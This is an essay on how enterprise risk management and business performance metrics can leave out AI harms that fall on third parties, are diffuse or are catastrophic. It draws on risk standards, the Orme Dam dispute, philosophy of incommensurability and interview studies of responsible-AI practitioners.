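# What gets dropped when AI risk must be expressed in business performance metrics

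## How companies record and rank risks

In enterprise risk management, an organisation looks for events that could upset its plans, judges how likely and how serious each one is, and decides how much to spend on it. Banks, airlines and grocery chains all do this, as do companies that build or sell artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the work is keeping a list of risks and monitoring a set of numbers.

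In many companies, a risk gets staff, money and attention only once it is tied to a number the business already tracks, such as revenue, customer churn (the rate at which customers leave), legal cost or uptime. This can help, because managers easily ignore a danger without a number. But an AI system can do harm that barely affects those numbers. The harm may be rare, fall on people who have no dealings with the company, be spread so thinly over millions of people that nobody complains, or be too large for the company to pay for. How much attention such harms get depends first on the tools the company uses to record and rank risks.

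### Three kinds of indicator

A key performance indicator (KPI) is a number a business uses to judge whether it is meeting its goals. A typical KPI for a company that sells an AI assistant is the share of subscribers who renew each month. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a measurable proxy for how large a risk currently is. To estimate the risk from scams, the same company might turn off its filters in a test, have the assistant write scam messages, and count how many testers fall for them. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measurable proxy for how well a safeguard works, such as the share of scam requests the filters block once they are turned back on.

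Beasley, Branson and Hancock (2010) distinguished key performance indicators (KPIs) from key risk indicators (KRIs) in *Developing Key Risk Indicators to Strengthen Enterprise Risk Management*. They wrote it for COSO, a private American body sponsored by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. They pointed out that KPIs mostly describe past results. For a firm that sells on credit, a KPI might be the number of bills its customers failed to pay last quarter. The matching KRI would help the firm anticipate missed payments, for instance by tracking the finances of its 25 largest customers for signs that they will soon be unable to pay.

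Business performance and safety can move in opposite directions, and with AI a single change can affect both. Suppose an update makes the assistant's writing more fluent and persuasive, and renewals rise from 90% to 93%. The same update makes the assistant better at writing scams, which now fool 40 testers in 100, up from 25. A manager who watches only renewals would miss the added risk. Conversely, if the company tightens its filters, the KCI improves, but the filters will also block some innocent requests, and a few annoyed customers will cancel.

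KRIs, like KPIs, measure what matters to the company. Beasley and colleagues start from the organisation's objectives, ask which events threaten them, and only then look for indicators. In one of their examples, a chain of family buffet restaurants tracks petrol prices. Expensive petrol leaves families with less to spend, but the chain tracks the price because those families will eat out less. They consider this narrow focus a benefit because it keeps managers from being "distracted by other information" with less bearing on the company's objectives. A company that followed their method would test its assistant for scam-writing only if it had first decided that fraud against strangers threatened one of its objectives.

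The method is also biased towards past events. To find a good key risk indicator (KRI), Beasley and colleagues advise working backwards from a past loss through the events that led to it, because an indicator close to the root cause leaves the most time to act. They concede that a company usually has no internal data on risks it has never faced, and suggest outside sources such as trade publications and registries of other firms' losses. They also warn that experts inside a business unit may prefer the metrics they already use to better ones that would require new analysis, and that a badly designed KRI can create a false sense of security.

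An indicator needs a level at which somebody acts. That level should follow from the company's risk tolerance, the largest risk it says it will accept. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) want AI developers to state this tolerance as a probability and a severity of harm. They graded the published safety policies of twelve developers, and all twelve scored below 25% on this point. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos and colleagues (2025) describe how to turn a tolerance into thresholds. For a given tolerance and key risk indicator (KRI) level, the key control indicator (KCI) has to reach a minimum level.

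Suppose, using invented figures, that a company will accept at most a 1% chance a year that criminals use its assistant for a fraud costing the public more than $10 million. Its experts estimate from the scam tests that the chance would be 20% without safeguards. The safeguards must then stop 19 out of 20 such frauds (20% × 1/20 = 1%), so the KCI threshold is 95%. If a new model raises the chance without safeguards to 50%, the threshold rises to 98%. If the safeguards fall short of that, Campos and colleagues would have the company pause development until they meet it.

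The weakest step is getting from a test score to "20%". Campos and colleagues call the reasoning behind this step a risk model. They suggest that experts choose the test tasks through a Delphi survey (repeated rounds of structured questioning) so that a given score has a definite real-world meaning. This takes much more work than counting renewals in a billing system.

### One line of a risk register

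A risk register is a company's list of its risks, usually with a likelihood, an impact, an owner and a planned response for each. Here is an invented entry from a company that fears its AI assistant will mix up customers' files.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Expected loss | Owner | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant shows one customer's files to another | 10% a year | $20 million | $2 million a year | Head of security | Access check costing $400,000 a year |

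The steps that fill in such a line appear in ISO's *Risk management* (2018), the guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization that companies know as ISO 31000. The line begins with identification: an engineer notices the assistant fetching the wrong file in a test and reports it. Analysis comes next. The security team puts the chance of a serious leak at 10% a year, and the finance team adds up legal costs, refunds and lost subscriptions to reach $20 million. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss, the probability of an event times the loss it would cause:

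0.10 × $20 million = $2 million a year.

Many companies write scores from 1 to 5 in these columns instead of percentages and dollars. ISO 31000 permits either. It acknowledges that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, which matters most when the consequences are severe, and recommends a combination of techniques for such events.

The company then compares the $2 million with criteria it set beforehand, a step ISO calls evaluation. If the rule is that any expected loss above $1 million a year needs a response, this one does. The company could drop the feature, remove the cause, make a leak less likely or less damaging, buy insurance, or knowingly accept the risk. The head of security proposes an access check that would cost $400,000 and cut the likelihood of a leak to 2%. That would reduce the expected loss to $400,000, saving $1.6 million a year.

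That comparison turns the line into a budget request. COSO's *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) states, "Every risk could be considered a request for resources." If the finance director agrees, the owner writes a treatment plan, which under ISO 31000 should cover the reasons for choosing the treatment, the people responsible, the actions, the resources, the timing and the measures of performance. The plan might include a key risk indicator (wrong files fetched per thousand test requests) and a trigger point at which the owner suspends the feature. The board will probably see no more than a green, yellow or red mark on a dashboard, and only if the risk ranks among the company's largest.

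The request succeeds because the company itself would otherwise expect to lose the $1.6 million. If the finance team had left the impact column blank, the head of security would have had only a worrying test result to justify the $400,000 cost.

### What the standards ask for

Four texts shape how companies build AI risk registers, and they differ on whether a risk must threaten a business objective to count.

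ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives can be of any kind, so a company could make "our product helps nobody commit fraud" one of them. ISO also says that the justification for treating a risk is "broader than solely economic considerations" and should take in the organisation's obligations, its voluntary commitments and the views of its stakeholders, a term that covers anyone a decision affects. All of this is advice, phrased with "should", and a company can follow as much of it as it likes. A third edition, which will replace the 2018 text, is at the committee draft stage.

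COSO comes closest to requiring that risks be tied to business performance. The tenth of the twenty principles in its 2017 framework is that the organisation identifies risk that "impacts the performance of strategy and business objectives". This wording excludes harms that don't affect strategy or objectives. But COSO also asks boards and managers to check whether the strategy fits the organisation's mission and core values, and regards a mismatch as one of the main ways organisations destroy value. A company that lists public safety among its core values could record harm to the public as a risk on that basis. However, the framework is voluntary, and each company chooses its own values.

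The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took a different starting point in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which is also voluntary. The framework's chapter on definitions, *Framing Risk* (2023), treats risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, and counts harm to individuals, communities, society and the planet in its own right. The *AI RMF Core* (2023), which lists outcomes an organisation should work towards, includes an item on defining an AI system's business value or context of business use. That item concerns what the system is for, and an organisation can include a risk in its analysis even if the risk has no effect on how it defines that value or use.

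NIST also says that organisations should document the risks they cannot or will not measure, and consider ways of tracking those for which no metric yet exists. It cautions that failure to measure a risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low. Its guidance on allocating resources is less protective. Organisations are to prioritise risks by impact, likelihood and "available resources or methods", so a serious risk that nobody knows how to reduce may wait behind a smaller one that is easier to fix. NIST leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance, which it defines as a readiness to bear risk in pursuit of objectives. In the fraud example above, the public would bear most of the risk. The one firm limit is that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage them.

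NIST is now revising the framework. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change. Misinformation, at least, does harm that is spread across many people and seldom appears in the accounts of the company whose system produced it.

ISO/IEC's *Information Technology* (2023), the AI management standard that companies call ISO 42001, is the only one of the four with mandatory wording. A company must meet its requirements to claim conformity. The standard defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", without mentioning objectives, but its risk assessment clause requires the company to identify risks that help or hinder its "AI objectives". The company sets these objectives itself, and they must be compatible with its strategic direction and measurable "if practicable". The same clause also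 requires it to assess consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself. A separate clause requires an impact assessment that covers only effects on people rather than the company, including the effects of foreseeable misuse. The company must take the findings into account in its risk assessment.

A company that conforms to ISO 42001 must examine harm to strangers even if the harm affects none of its KPIs. But the standard lets the company set its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it can judge the harm acceptable, have the designated managers approve the remaining risk, and spend nothing to reduce it.

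None of the four texts requires companies to link a risk to a KPI before recording it. A manager who insists on such a link can find some support in COSO's tenth principle, but very little in the other three texts. Managers insist on it mainly because of how companies allocate money.

### A company with five harms

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant. It has net assets of $2 billion (what it owns minus what it owes), and the assistant handles 1 billion conversations a year for 10 million users. The company faces five harms:

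- **Harm A.** The service suffers ten outages a year, and each costs the company $1 million.
- **Harm B.** With the assistant's help, criminals defraud 20,000 strangers a year of $1,000 each.
- **Harm C.** In one conversation in 10 million the assistant gives dangerous medical advice, which costs each victim $50,000.
- **Harm D.** The assistant leads its users to make slightly worse decisions, at a cost to every user of $2 a year.
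- **Harm E.** Each year there is a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion of damage.

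## Commensuration: putting different harms on one scale

The five harms are outages, thefts, injuries, poor decisions and a disaster that will probably never happen. They come in different units, so comparing them means converting them to a common one. The simplest way is to calculate each harm's expected annual loss, whoever bears it.

| Harm | Expected amount per year | Cost of each | Total per year |
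|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 outages | $1 million | $10 million |
| B | 20,000 fraud victims | $1,000 | $20 million |
| C | 100 victims of medical advice | $50,000 | $5 million |
| D | 10 million users deciding slightly worse | $2 | $20 million |
| E | 1/10,000 of a disaster | $1 trillion | $100 million |

Sociologists call this commensuration, which means comparing different things by turning them into amounts of one common measure. It makes budgeting much easier, because the company can see that Harm E is five times as large as Harm B. But it also assigns the same value, $20 million, to Harms B and D, although Harm B consists of crimes that take $1,000 from each victim and Harm D consists of losses that few users would notice. Anyone who relies on the last column treats this difference as unimportant.

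Commensuration differs from measurement, pricing and ranking. Counting 20,000 fraud victims is measurement, but the count does not show how a fraud compares with an outage. Pricing is commensuration with money as the common measure. Companies that score every impact from 1 to 5 are commensurating without pricing. Ranking puts things in order and does not need a common measure, since a committee can rank by voting. Many published rankings do use one, however. *U.S. News & World Report* ranks American law schools by a single formula, even though some schools train corporate lawyers and others aim at public service.

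In 2008, Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens complained that sociologists had still paid little attention to the spread of quantification, as Berman and Hirschman recall in *The Sociology of Quantification*. By then, Espeland had spent years studying a federal agency that tried to put a community's home on the same scale as flood control.

### The Orme Dam

For more than 40 years the US Bureau of Reclamation wanted to build the Orme Dam where the Salt and Verde rivers meet in Arizona. The dam would have flooded most of the Fort McDowell reservation, home to about 400 people, most of them Yavapai. Espeland (1994), in *Legally Mediated Identity*, described the dispute, drawing partly on a year's work as a social analyst on the bureau's study of the dam.

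For the first 30 years, the bureau's reports on the project did not mention the Yavapai. That changed because of the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the effects of their plans and compare alternatives. In 1976, the bureau published its first analysis of how the dam would affect the Yavapai. Its consultants concluded that the Yavapai would probably survive this relocation because they had survived earlier forced ones. The bureau later withdrew the document.

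The bureau began a much larger study in 1978. Engineers had dominated it since 1902, but by then NEPA had required it to hire planners, sociologists and biologists. The new staff wanted a procedure that courts and the public would accept as fair, and they borrowed one from economic and psychological models of rational choice. They expressed economic effects in dollars and measured public preferences by asking about trade-offs. They rated and weighted each social effect, then combined the results into one figure for each plan. That figure included the forced relocation of the Yavapai, the relocation of some other residents and the reduction in floods.

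Suppose, using invented figures, that relocating the Yavapai rates −10 with a weight of 5, and reducing floods rates +6 with a weight of 9. The plan then scores −50 + 54 = +4, a slight improvement in social well-being. The relocation is counted, with a bad rating and a substantial weight, but the flood control more than offsets it.

The real planners also gave the Yavapai's tie to their land a large weight, but the Yavapai objected to weighting it at all. "The land is our mother," one teenager said. "You don't sell your mother." Planners often took such refusals as requests for more money. Dobbin (1999), in a review of *The Struggle for Water*, Espeland's later book on the case, compares these misunderstandings to a comedy routine.

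Some of what mattered most to the Yavapai could not enter the model even with a generous weight. The model compared the futures expected under different plans, so anything that was the same under every plan dropped out. In the winter of 1875 the government had marched about 1,400 people, most of them Yavapai, some 200 miles to another reservation, and many died on the way. Because this had already happened, it could not change any plan's score. The order that created the Fort McDowell reservation had promised the Yavapai that nobody would force them from their land again. One man asked where the studies said that "you shouldn't break a promise". The model also had no formal way to show that the people who lost their land would not be the people who gained the water.

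In September 1981 nearly 100 Yavapai walked 32 miles through the desert to the state capitol in Phoenix, in temperatures of up to 110°F, to re-enact the 1875 march. Later that year the Secretary of the Interior, James Watt, decided against the dam. The government chose instead to raise one existing dam, replace another and build a new one elsewhere.

### Goods that may have no common measure

The Yavapai were claiming that their land was incommensurable with money. Philosophers use the word in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Incommensurable Values* calls two things incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good.

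The usual argument that such cases exist uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a choice between two careers. Someone could succeed as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a small rise in the lawyer's salary would make the legal career better. Many people think it would not, which would mean the careers were not equal. Critics reply that one career may be better without our knowing which, or that "better" is a vague word with borderline cases, like "bald". The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that such careers can be comparable through a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls "on a par".

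Raz's other argument is closer to what the Yavapai said. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks this is because believing that companionship can't be exchanged for money is part of having that kind of relationship, not because companionship is worth more. Espeland applies the idea to Fort McDowell, where refusing to price the land was part of being Yavapai. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on social conventions. That is a fair worry for a theory of value, but a planner has less reason to share it, because if a community lives by such a convention, flooding its land destroys something that a payment cannot give back.

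The problem is starkest when a company records a death as a legal cost. Suppose a company's AI medical assistant gives advice that kills two users a year, and its lawyers expect one family in five to win a claim, for $5 million each time. The company therefore enters each death in its risk register at the expected legal cost, 0.2 × $5 million = $1 million.

It is hard to prove that a death is incommensurable with money in the strict sense, and the company's critics don't need to prove it. If a death followed by a $5 million payment were exactly as good as no death, then adding $1,000 to the payment would make it better for the user to have died. Hardly anyone would accept that, but most people would explain it by saying that the death is worse even with the payment, which is still a comparison. The philosopher James Griffin also points out that a loss can be irreplaceable and still be comparable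 with other things.

The $1 million entry is wrong for the simpler reason that it measures the company's bill. Better lawyers might halve that bill even if two users still died every year. In American courts, damages for a death often depend partly on the victim's lost earnings, so a pensioner's death can cost a company less than a surgeon's. The entry also leaves out what the company owes its users. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson imagines someone who can save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship, and argues that we would ask what that person owes to each rather than which is worth more. Chang replies that some comparisons still have to be made. The company, for example, has to decide how much to spend on preventing the next death.

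### When people respond to the number

Measuring people can also change how they behave, an effect called reactivity. Espeland and the sociologist Michael Sauder studied it in American law schools and discuss the work in an interview, *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021). Applicants used the *U.S. News* ranking to choose a school, so deans had to care about it even if they thought it a poor guide to quality. Some administrators knew of colleagues who had lost their jobs because their numbers were too low. Candidates for dean could expect a question about their plans for the ranking.

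Reactivity can be useful, since a company that starts counting successful scams may work harder to stop them. But according to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people treat it as a target. Suppose a company's filters block 900 of 1,000 test scam requests, or 90%, and managers promise the team a bonus for reaching 95%. The team adds another 1,000 requests so crude that the filters catch every one. The filters now block 1,900 of 2,000 requests, or 95%, but criminals succeed as often as before.

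Both problems require a number for people to respond to. A harm that nobody counts has no such number, so it needs a different remedy. Auditing the scam test or changing it regularly would help against padding, but it would do nothing at a company that reports its revenue, retention and uptime honestly and has never measured how many strangers its assistant helps to defraud. The problems can still make each other worse, because staff who work hard on the numbers that managers watch have less time for everything else.

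### Five ways to lose a harm

Between the event in the world and the figure in front of a manager, a harm can go missing in at least five ways.

| What happens | AI example |
|---|---|
| The company leaves the harm out. | The risk register has no line for fraud against strangers (Harm B). |
| A proxy replaces it. | Satisfaction ratings stand in for the quality of users' decisions (Harm D). |
| The scale caps it. | A $1 trillion disaster (Harm E) goes in at $2 billion, which is all the company has to lose. |
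| An average hides it. | A hundred dangerous medical answers (Harm C) leave a safety score of 99.99999%. |
| The company defers it until someone can measure it. | Emotional dependence on the assistant must wait until researchers agree on a scale. |

The bureau left the Yavapai out for 30 years. Its later social score was closer to an average because it combined the effects on people who would lose their homes and people who would escape floods into one total.

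Organizations often use proxies because the data already exist. Berman and Hirschman take the term "data inertia" from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who studied how international bodies measure violence against women and human trafficking. The experts she studied had little capacity to collect new data, so what they could count depended largely on the data they already had. An AI company has satisfaction ratings for millions of conversations, but to find out whether users made worse decisions, it would have to follow them for months afterwards.

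Deferral is the hardest of the five to object to, because waiting for a better measure sounds responsible. OpenAI's safety framework, for instance, lists "measurable" among its criteria for the severe risks it tracks. But deferral can affect even a harm that experts have priced for decades. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) weakened pollution rules for power plant turbines that burn fossil fuels. EPA's accompanying *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) no longer put a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026), EPA's reason was that its earlier practice had often given the public "false precision and confidence". The agency said it would resume once it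 was "confident enough in the modeling", as quoted in Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments*.

### The case for a common scale

Defenders of cost-benefit analysis point out that refusing to price something doesn't remove the trade-off. Suppose the company whose medical assistant kills two users a year could prevent both deaths with a better filter that costs $6 million a year. If the company turns it down, it has decided that preventing a death is not worth $3 million, whether or not anyone writes that figure down. Other people can challenge the figure only if it is written down.

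Economists have a standard way of choosing the figure, the value of a statistical life. It is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to reduce that risk by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die:

100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 death avoided.

The value of a statistical life in this group is therefore $10 million. The figure is invented, but the method is real. The figure applies to small risks spread over many people, before anyone knows who will die, so it doesn't imply that any of them would agree to die for $10 million. This considerably weakens the objection that a life has no price.

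At $10 million each, preventing two deaths is worth $20 million, so the $6 million filter is clearly worth buying. At the expected legal cost of $1 million each, the benefit is $2 million, and the company would reject the filter. Both calculations put deaths on a dollar scale, but the results differ because the first uses what people would pay to stay alive and the second uses what the company expects to pay when they die. Many complaints about pricing a life are really about using the company's expected cost as the price.

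The method has weaknesses. Poor people can't pay as much to avoid a risk, so a separate figure for each income group would make their deaths count for less. American regulators generally use one figure for everyone. People may also be more willing to accept a risk they have chosen than an equal risk that a company imposes on them.

The turbine rule shows what can happen when a benefit has no dollar figure. *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (NPR, 2026, republished by GBH) reports that the agency still counted what pollution controls cost industry. Richard Revesz, an environmental law expert at New York University, told NPR that benefits without a dollar figure are easier to ignore. Suppose a rule costs industry $100 million and prevents 50 deaths. If each prevented death is valued at $10 million, the rule has a net benefit of $400 million. If the benefit is left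 blank, the rule appears to be a $100 million loss. Kip Viscusi, a law professor who helped develop the government's system for pricing health risks, told Newsday that using a zero value for lives saved was "unprecedented".

The agency rejected that description. Its press secretary said it still considers health benefits and has only stopped putting a dollar amount on them. Jeffrey Holmstead, a lawyer who once ran its air pollution office, told NPR that the law does not prescribe a particular method, and that some of the agency's rules on hazardous pollutants already describe health benefits without pricing them. Those points are reasonable in principle, but the turbine rule contained no analysis of health benefits, according to Health Policy Watch.

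Uncertainty also doesn't justify leaving a figure blank. In the invented example, suppose the experts can say only that the rule would prevent between 20 and 80 deaths. The benefit is then between $200 million and $800 million. Reporting that range avoids false precision, and the answer is still clear because even the lowest figure is twice the cost.

Another argument for numbers is that they constrain officials, because an agency that must publish its weights has to defend them. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter argued that people with secure authority can rely on their own judgement, but officials whom outsiders distrust turn to numbers because they need a rule that others can check. Espeland quotes Porter's remark that rigour is most prized when there is a political need for its "odor of objectivity". The phrase is unflattering, but the need is often real. Before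 NEPA, Espeland writes, the bureau often excluded information that was hard to quantify or that counted against building a dam.

Berman and Hirschman are less hopeful, describing the politics of making numbers as closed and technocratic, with experts deciding what to count. Once a number becomes established, people forget the choices behind it. Discretion shifts to the choice of weights and categories, where fewer people look for it. Many numbers also have no effect. Merry found that a United Nations office put a great deal of work into human rights indicators that hardly anyone used.

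The Orme Dam case partly supports both sides. The Yavapai were right that a larger weight could not repair the model, because a broken promise is not an amount that can be multiplied. But they were worse off in the years when the bureau did not mention them at all. Espeland thinks the bureau would surely have built the dam if NEPA had not made it prepare alternatives. In another review of *The Struggle for Water*, McCool partly credits "number-crunching bureaucrats" with stopping the dam. The model's entry for the Yavapai was distorted, but it gave them something to dispute, and they supplied the history themselves by marching to Phoenix.

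A company can record a harm in dollars, for example as a range of $200 million to $800 million, and also record how many people would die, who they are and which promises it would be breaking. Someone then has to weigh these against each other. In *Realms of Value*, a study of a conflict over public land in Utah, Trainor (2006) proposes doing this through collaborative discussion, which needs no common metric, and acknowledges that it is difficult in theory and in practice. In a company, the discussion usually takes place when managers divide up the budget. Most of the other requests are already in dollars, so staff who want money to prevent a harm often translate it into business terms.

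## When staff must make a business case for preventing harm

Staff put harms into business terms because they expect money to go to whatever improves the company's numbers. If they are right, a harm that never affects those numbers will lose out however serious it is. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Resources inside a company follow its key performance indicators (KPIs).
2. KPIs register a harm only if it reaches the company, in countable form, within the reporting period.
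3. Some serious AI harms do not.
4. So those harms get too little attention.

An outage (Harm A) affects the company within minutes, and the finance team can add up its cost by the end of the quarter. Fraud against strangers (Harm B) costs the company nothing unless somebody traces it back to the assistant. Nobody charges the company for slightly worse decisions (Harm D), and the trillion-dollar disaster (Harm E) will almost certainly not happen in any given quarter.

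Premise 1 can have exceptions. A founder may pay for safety out of conviction, and a court can make a company pay for a stranger's injury. The argument still holds if a harm with no KPI usually gets less money than an equally large harm with one. Researchers have looked for this tendency mainly by asking people who work in technology companies.

### What staff report

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. The interviewees worked on responsible AI, the industry's name for work on fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. Those in product teams often had to express their work as clicks, new users or churn, even when these metrics did not fit. Employers most commonly judged the interviewees on work that brought in revenue. Rakova and colleagues describe the extra labour of translating responsible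 AI into "ill-fitting terms and metrics".

Eleven of the 26 volunteered for this work on top of their official jobs. So a problem can get some attention without a KPI, but in these cases the company was not paying for the work. Several companies set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models close to release.

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. Many described "North Star" metrics, the main numbers a company wants its teams to improve. One interviewee, whom they call Dave, said "quarterly goals will get in the way" however much people want to do a good job. Early in his career, someone advised him to get the chief executive to make one North Star metric about ethics or fairness.

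Another interviewee, a director outside the ethics teams, said he had never consulted his company's fairness team because each team had its own standards and launch metrics, and ethical issues rarely surfaced. Academics had publicly criticised his company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

The largest collection of such evidence is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies of industry practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies often give responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Teams are short of staff, product managers leave them little time for testing, and leaders push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch.

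This evidence for premise 1 is weaker than the count suggests. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and people who do underfunded work have a reason to say it deserves more funding. Only two studies ran controlled experiments. More than 120 of the studies also report that practitioners lack expertise or training, which would hold the work back even with a generous budget.

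The evidence is even thinner for companies that build the most capable models. Most of the studies concern older predictive systems, and Deng and colleagues call for research inside labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In those labs, teams compete for computing power as well as money. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a lab that divides its chips between serving customers, developing stronger models and making models safer. Because a chip used for safety research can't do the other two jobs, a safety team has to justify its share against both. The model is theoretical, so it can't show how real labs choose.

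A change over time gives better support for premise 1. In studies from before 2023, staff who documented how they had built and tested a model usually did so on their own initiative, and their employers rarely rewarded them. Deng and colleagues found several recent studies in which good documentation had become one of some practitioners' KPIs, which kept them documenting even though the work was laborious. The earlier and later studies covered different people, so other changes may explain part of the difference.

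If premise 1 is true, a company can also use it to fix the problem by adding a KPI for the harm or tying bonuses to safety numbers. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed wanted product teams to have KPIs for responsible AI. Others thought misleading metrics were a bigger threat than missing ones. Practitioners in the later studies worried that documentation would become box-ticking.

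### The proof that managers ask for

Ali and colleagues interviewed James, a former intern at a company whose business depended on keeping users engaged. His team studied whether to slow some activity on the platform to prevent harm. To persuade managers, they had to show that the company would lose more money by doing nothing than by slowing the activity. James saw no evidence that strong while he was there.

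An invented example based on Harm B, the fraud that costs strangers $20 million a year, shows the difficulty. Suppose the company could prevent half of it by adding a delay whenever a user asks for the same message to many recipients. That would save strangers $10 million a year. A two-week test shows that some honest customers cancel because of the delay, which would cost the company $3 million a year.

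To win on business grounds, the staff must show that the delay would save the company more than $3 million. They guess that there is a 1% chance each year of a fraud scandal that would cost it $200 million, and that halving the fraud would halve the chance. The delay would then save the company

0.5% × $200 million = $1 million a year.

The company rejects the delay, although it would save strangers more than three times what it costs the company. If the true chance of a scandal were 10%, the delay would save the company $10 million a year and easily pay for itself. The $3 million comes from a test that anyone can repeat, but the 1% is a guess, and the staff can't prove that the true chance is 10% because the company has never had such a scandal.

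Without such proof, managers at James's company kept favouring products that increased engagement. Collecting the proof also took time that staff could have spent preventing the harm.

Staff can still object without proof, but at their own risk. Companies judge people by their contribution to the main metrics, so delaying a launch can hurt a career. Sam, another interviewee, called being loud about putting on the brakes "a risky thing to do". Dave started the AI ethics work at one company but left because he had no protection and expected to be the one who would have to blow the whistle if something went wrong.

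Several interviewees said staff from marginalised groups were more likely to face this pressure. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from past technological disasters, recommends that organisations instead reward "curmudgeons", people who habitually look for what could go wrong.

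### Four arguments for funding, and what they leave out

Deng and colleagues list four arguments that practitioners consider useful for winning support. The last column of this table applies them to the company with five harms.

| Argument | What the manager hears | Harm it can leave without a sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term profit and reputation | Prevention costs less than a scandal. | Harm that nobody would trace to the company, such as slightly worse decisions (D) |
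| Customer demand | Buyers are asking for this. | Harm to people who buy nothing, such as fraud victims (B) |
| Regulation | We can't sell the product without it. | Harm that no law covers |
| Lower effort | This will hardly take any time. | Harm that is difficult to test for, such as a disaster that has never happened (E) |

Arguments about reputation work best for harms that would make a good news story. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed asked in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. Others argued that fixing a problem before launch is much cheaper than fixing it afterwards. Both arguments work for dangerous medical advice (Harm C), because there is a victim and a transcript. But practitioners in many of the reviewed studies warned that appeals to profit tend to produce superficial changes, and some companies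 adopted fairness tools mainly for publicity.

A milder form of the profit argument is to present ethics as product quality. Kate, one of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed, rarely uses the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offers to help them make a better product. This approach fits a system that works badly for some of its users, but not Harm B, because an assistant that writes fluent, persuasive scams is giving its paying user what they asked for.

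Customer demand brings in money sooner than reputation does. In two of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, work on explaining a model's decisions gained support once customers visibly wanted it. A bank that buys the assistant might likewise demand protection against fraud if its own account holders were losing money, but the fraud victims have no contract to cancel.

Regulation is probably the strongest of the four. Practitioners ranked privacy highest in all four of the reviewed surveys that compared responsible-AI concerns, and they already faced privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. Even a law that is not yet in force can lead a company to hire staff and write policies, but a company can do both without changing its product. In regulated fields such as finance and healthcare, companies often formally required fairness testing but gave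 staff little systematic help with it.

Making the work easier avoids much of the fight over money. Free software can now compare a model's error rates for different groups, so teams no longer have to write their own code to do it. But people may use whatever the software offers. One study in the review found that many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that their model was fair.

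When one of these arguments fails, another may work. For example, a new law could give staff a business case for protecting fraud victims where customer demand does not. The case for preventing Harm D is harder to make. Although its victims are customers, they can't complain to a company, a journalist or a regulator until they notice that their decisions have become worse.

### Which harms already have measures

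Even a manager who wants to add a KPI needs something to measure. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of AI ethics from 257 computing papers and sorted them by the type of harm each could indicate.

| Type of harm | Measures | What one of them counts |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to relationships, privacy, control or well-being | 231 | How often users follow an AI's suggestions |
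| Harm to society at large | 205 | Energy a system uses |
| Lost resources or opportunities | 198 | Loan approvals in one group compared with another |
| Demeaning or missing portrayals of groups | 104 | Share of content showing each group |
| Worse service for some groups | 53 | Differences in accuracy between groups |

Although there are many measures, about 90% of them concern fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. The measures of harm to society all concern either the environment or people's ability to understand a system. Rismani and colleagues found none for cultural, socio-economic, or political and civic harm, and none for violence that technology makes easier.

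The search mainly covered papers published up to August 2023 that tied a measure to an ethical principle. It would therefore have missed many newer tests, including most tests of whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack. The gaps reflect what one research community had chosen to measure by then, and other researchers may have filled some of them since.

Managers also need to know which results on a measure call for action. Only 213 of the 791 measures, or 27%, came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. One person interviewed by Ali and colleagues said that when he recommended fairness toolkits, engineers asked him whether the threshold was 80% or 85%, and often there was no clear answer.

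The most serious gap is the lack of evidence connecting measurements to harms. Rismani and colleagues found no case of researchers tracing a measurement of one part of a system to a harm that users later experienced. None of the papers discussed how its measure could support long-term monitoring, although a few tracked energy use or emissions during training and deployment. For Harm D, the company could use an existing measure of how far an AI's advice shifts people's decisions, but that would not show whether the decisions turned out worse.

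### Does the business case work anyway?

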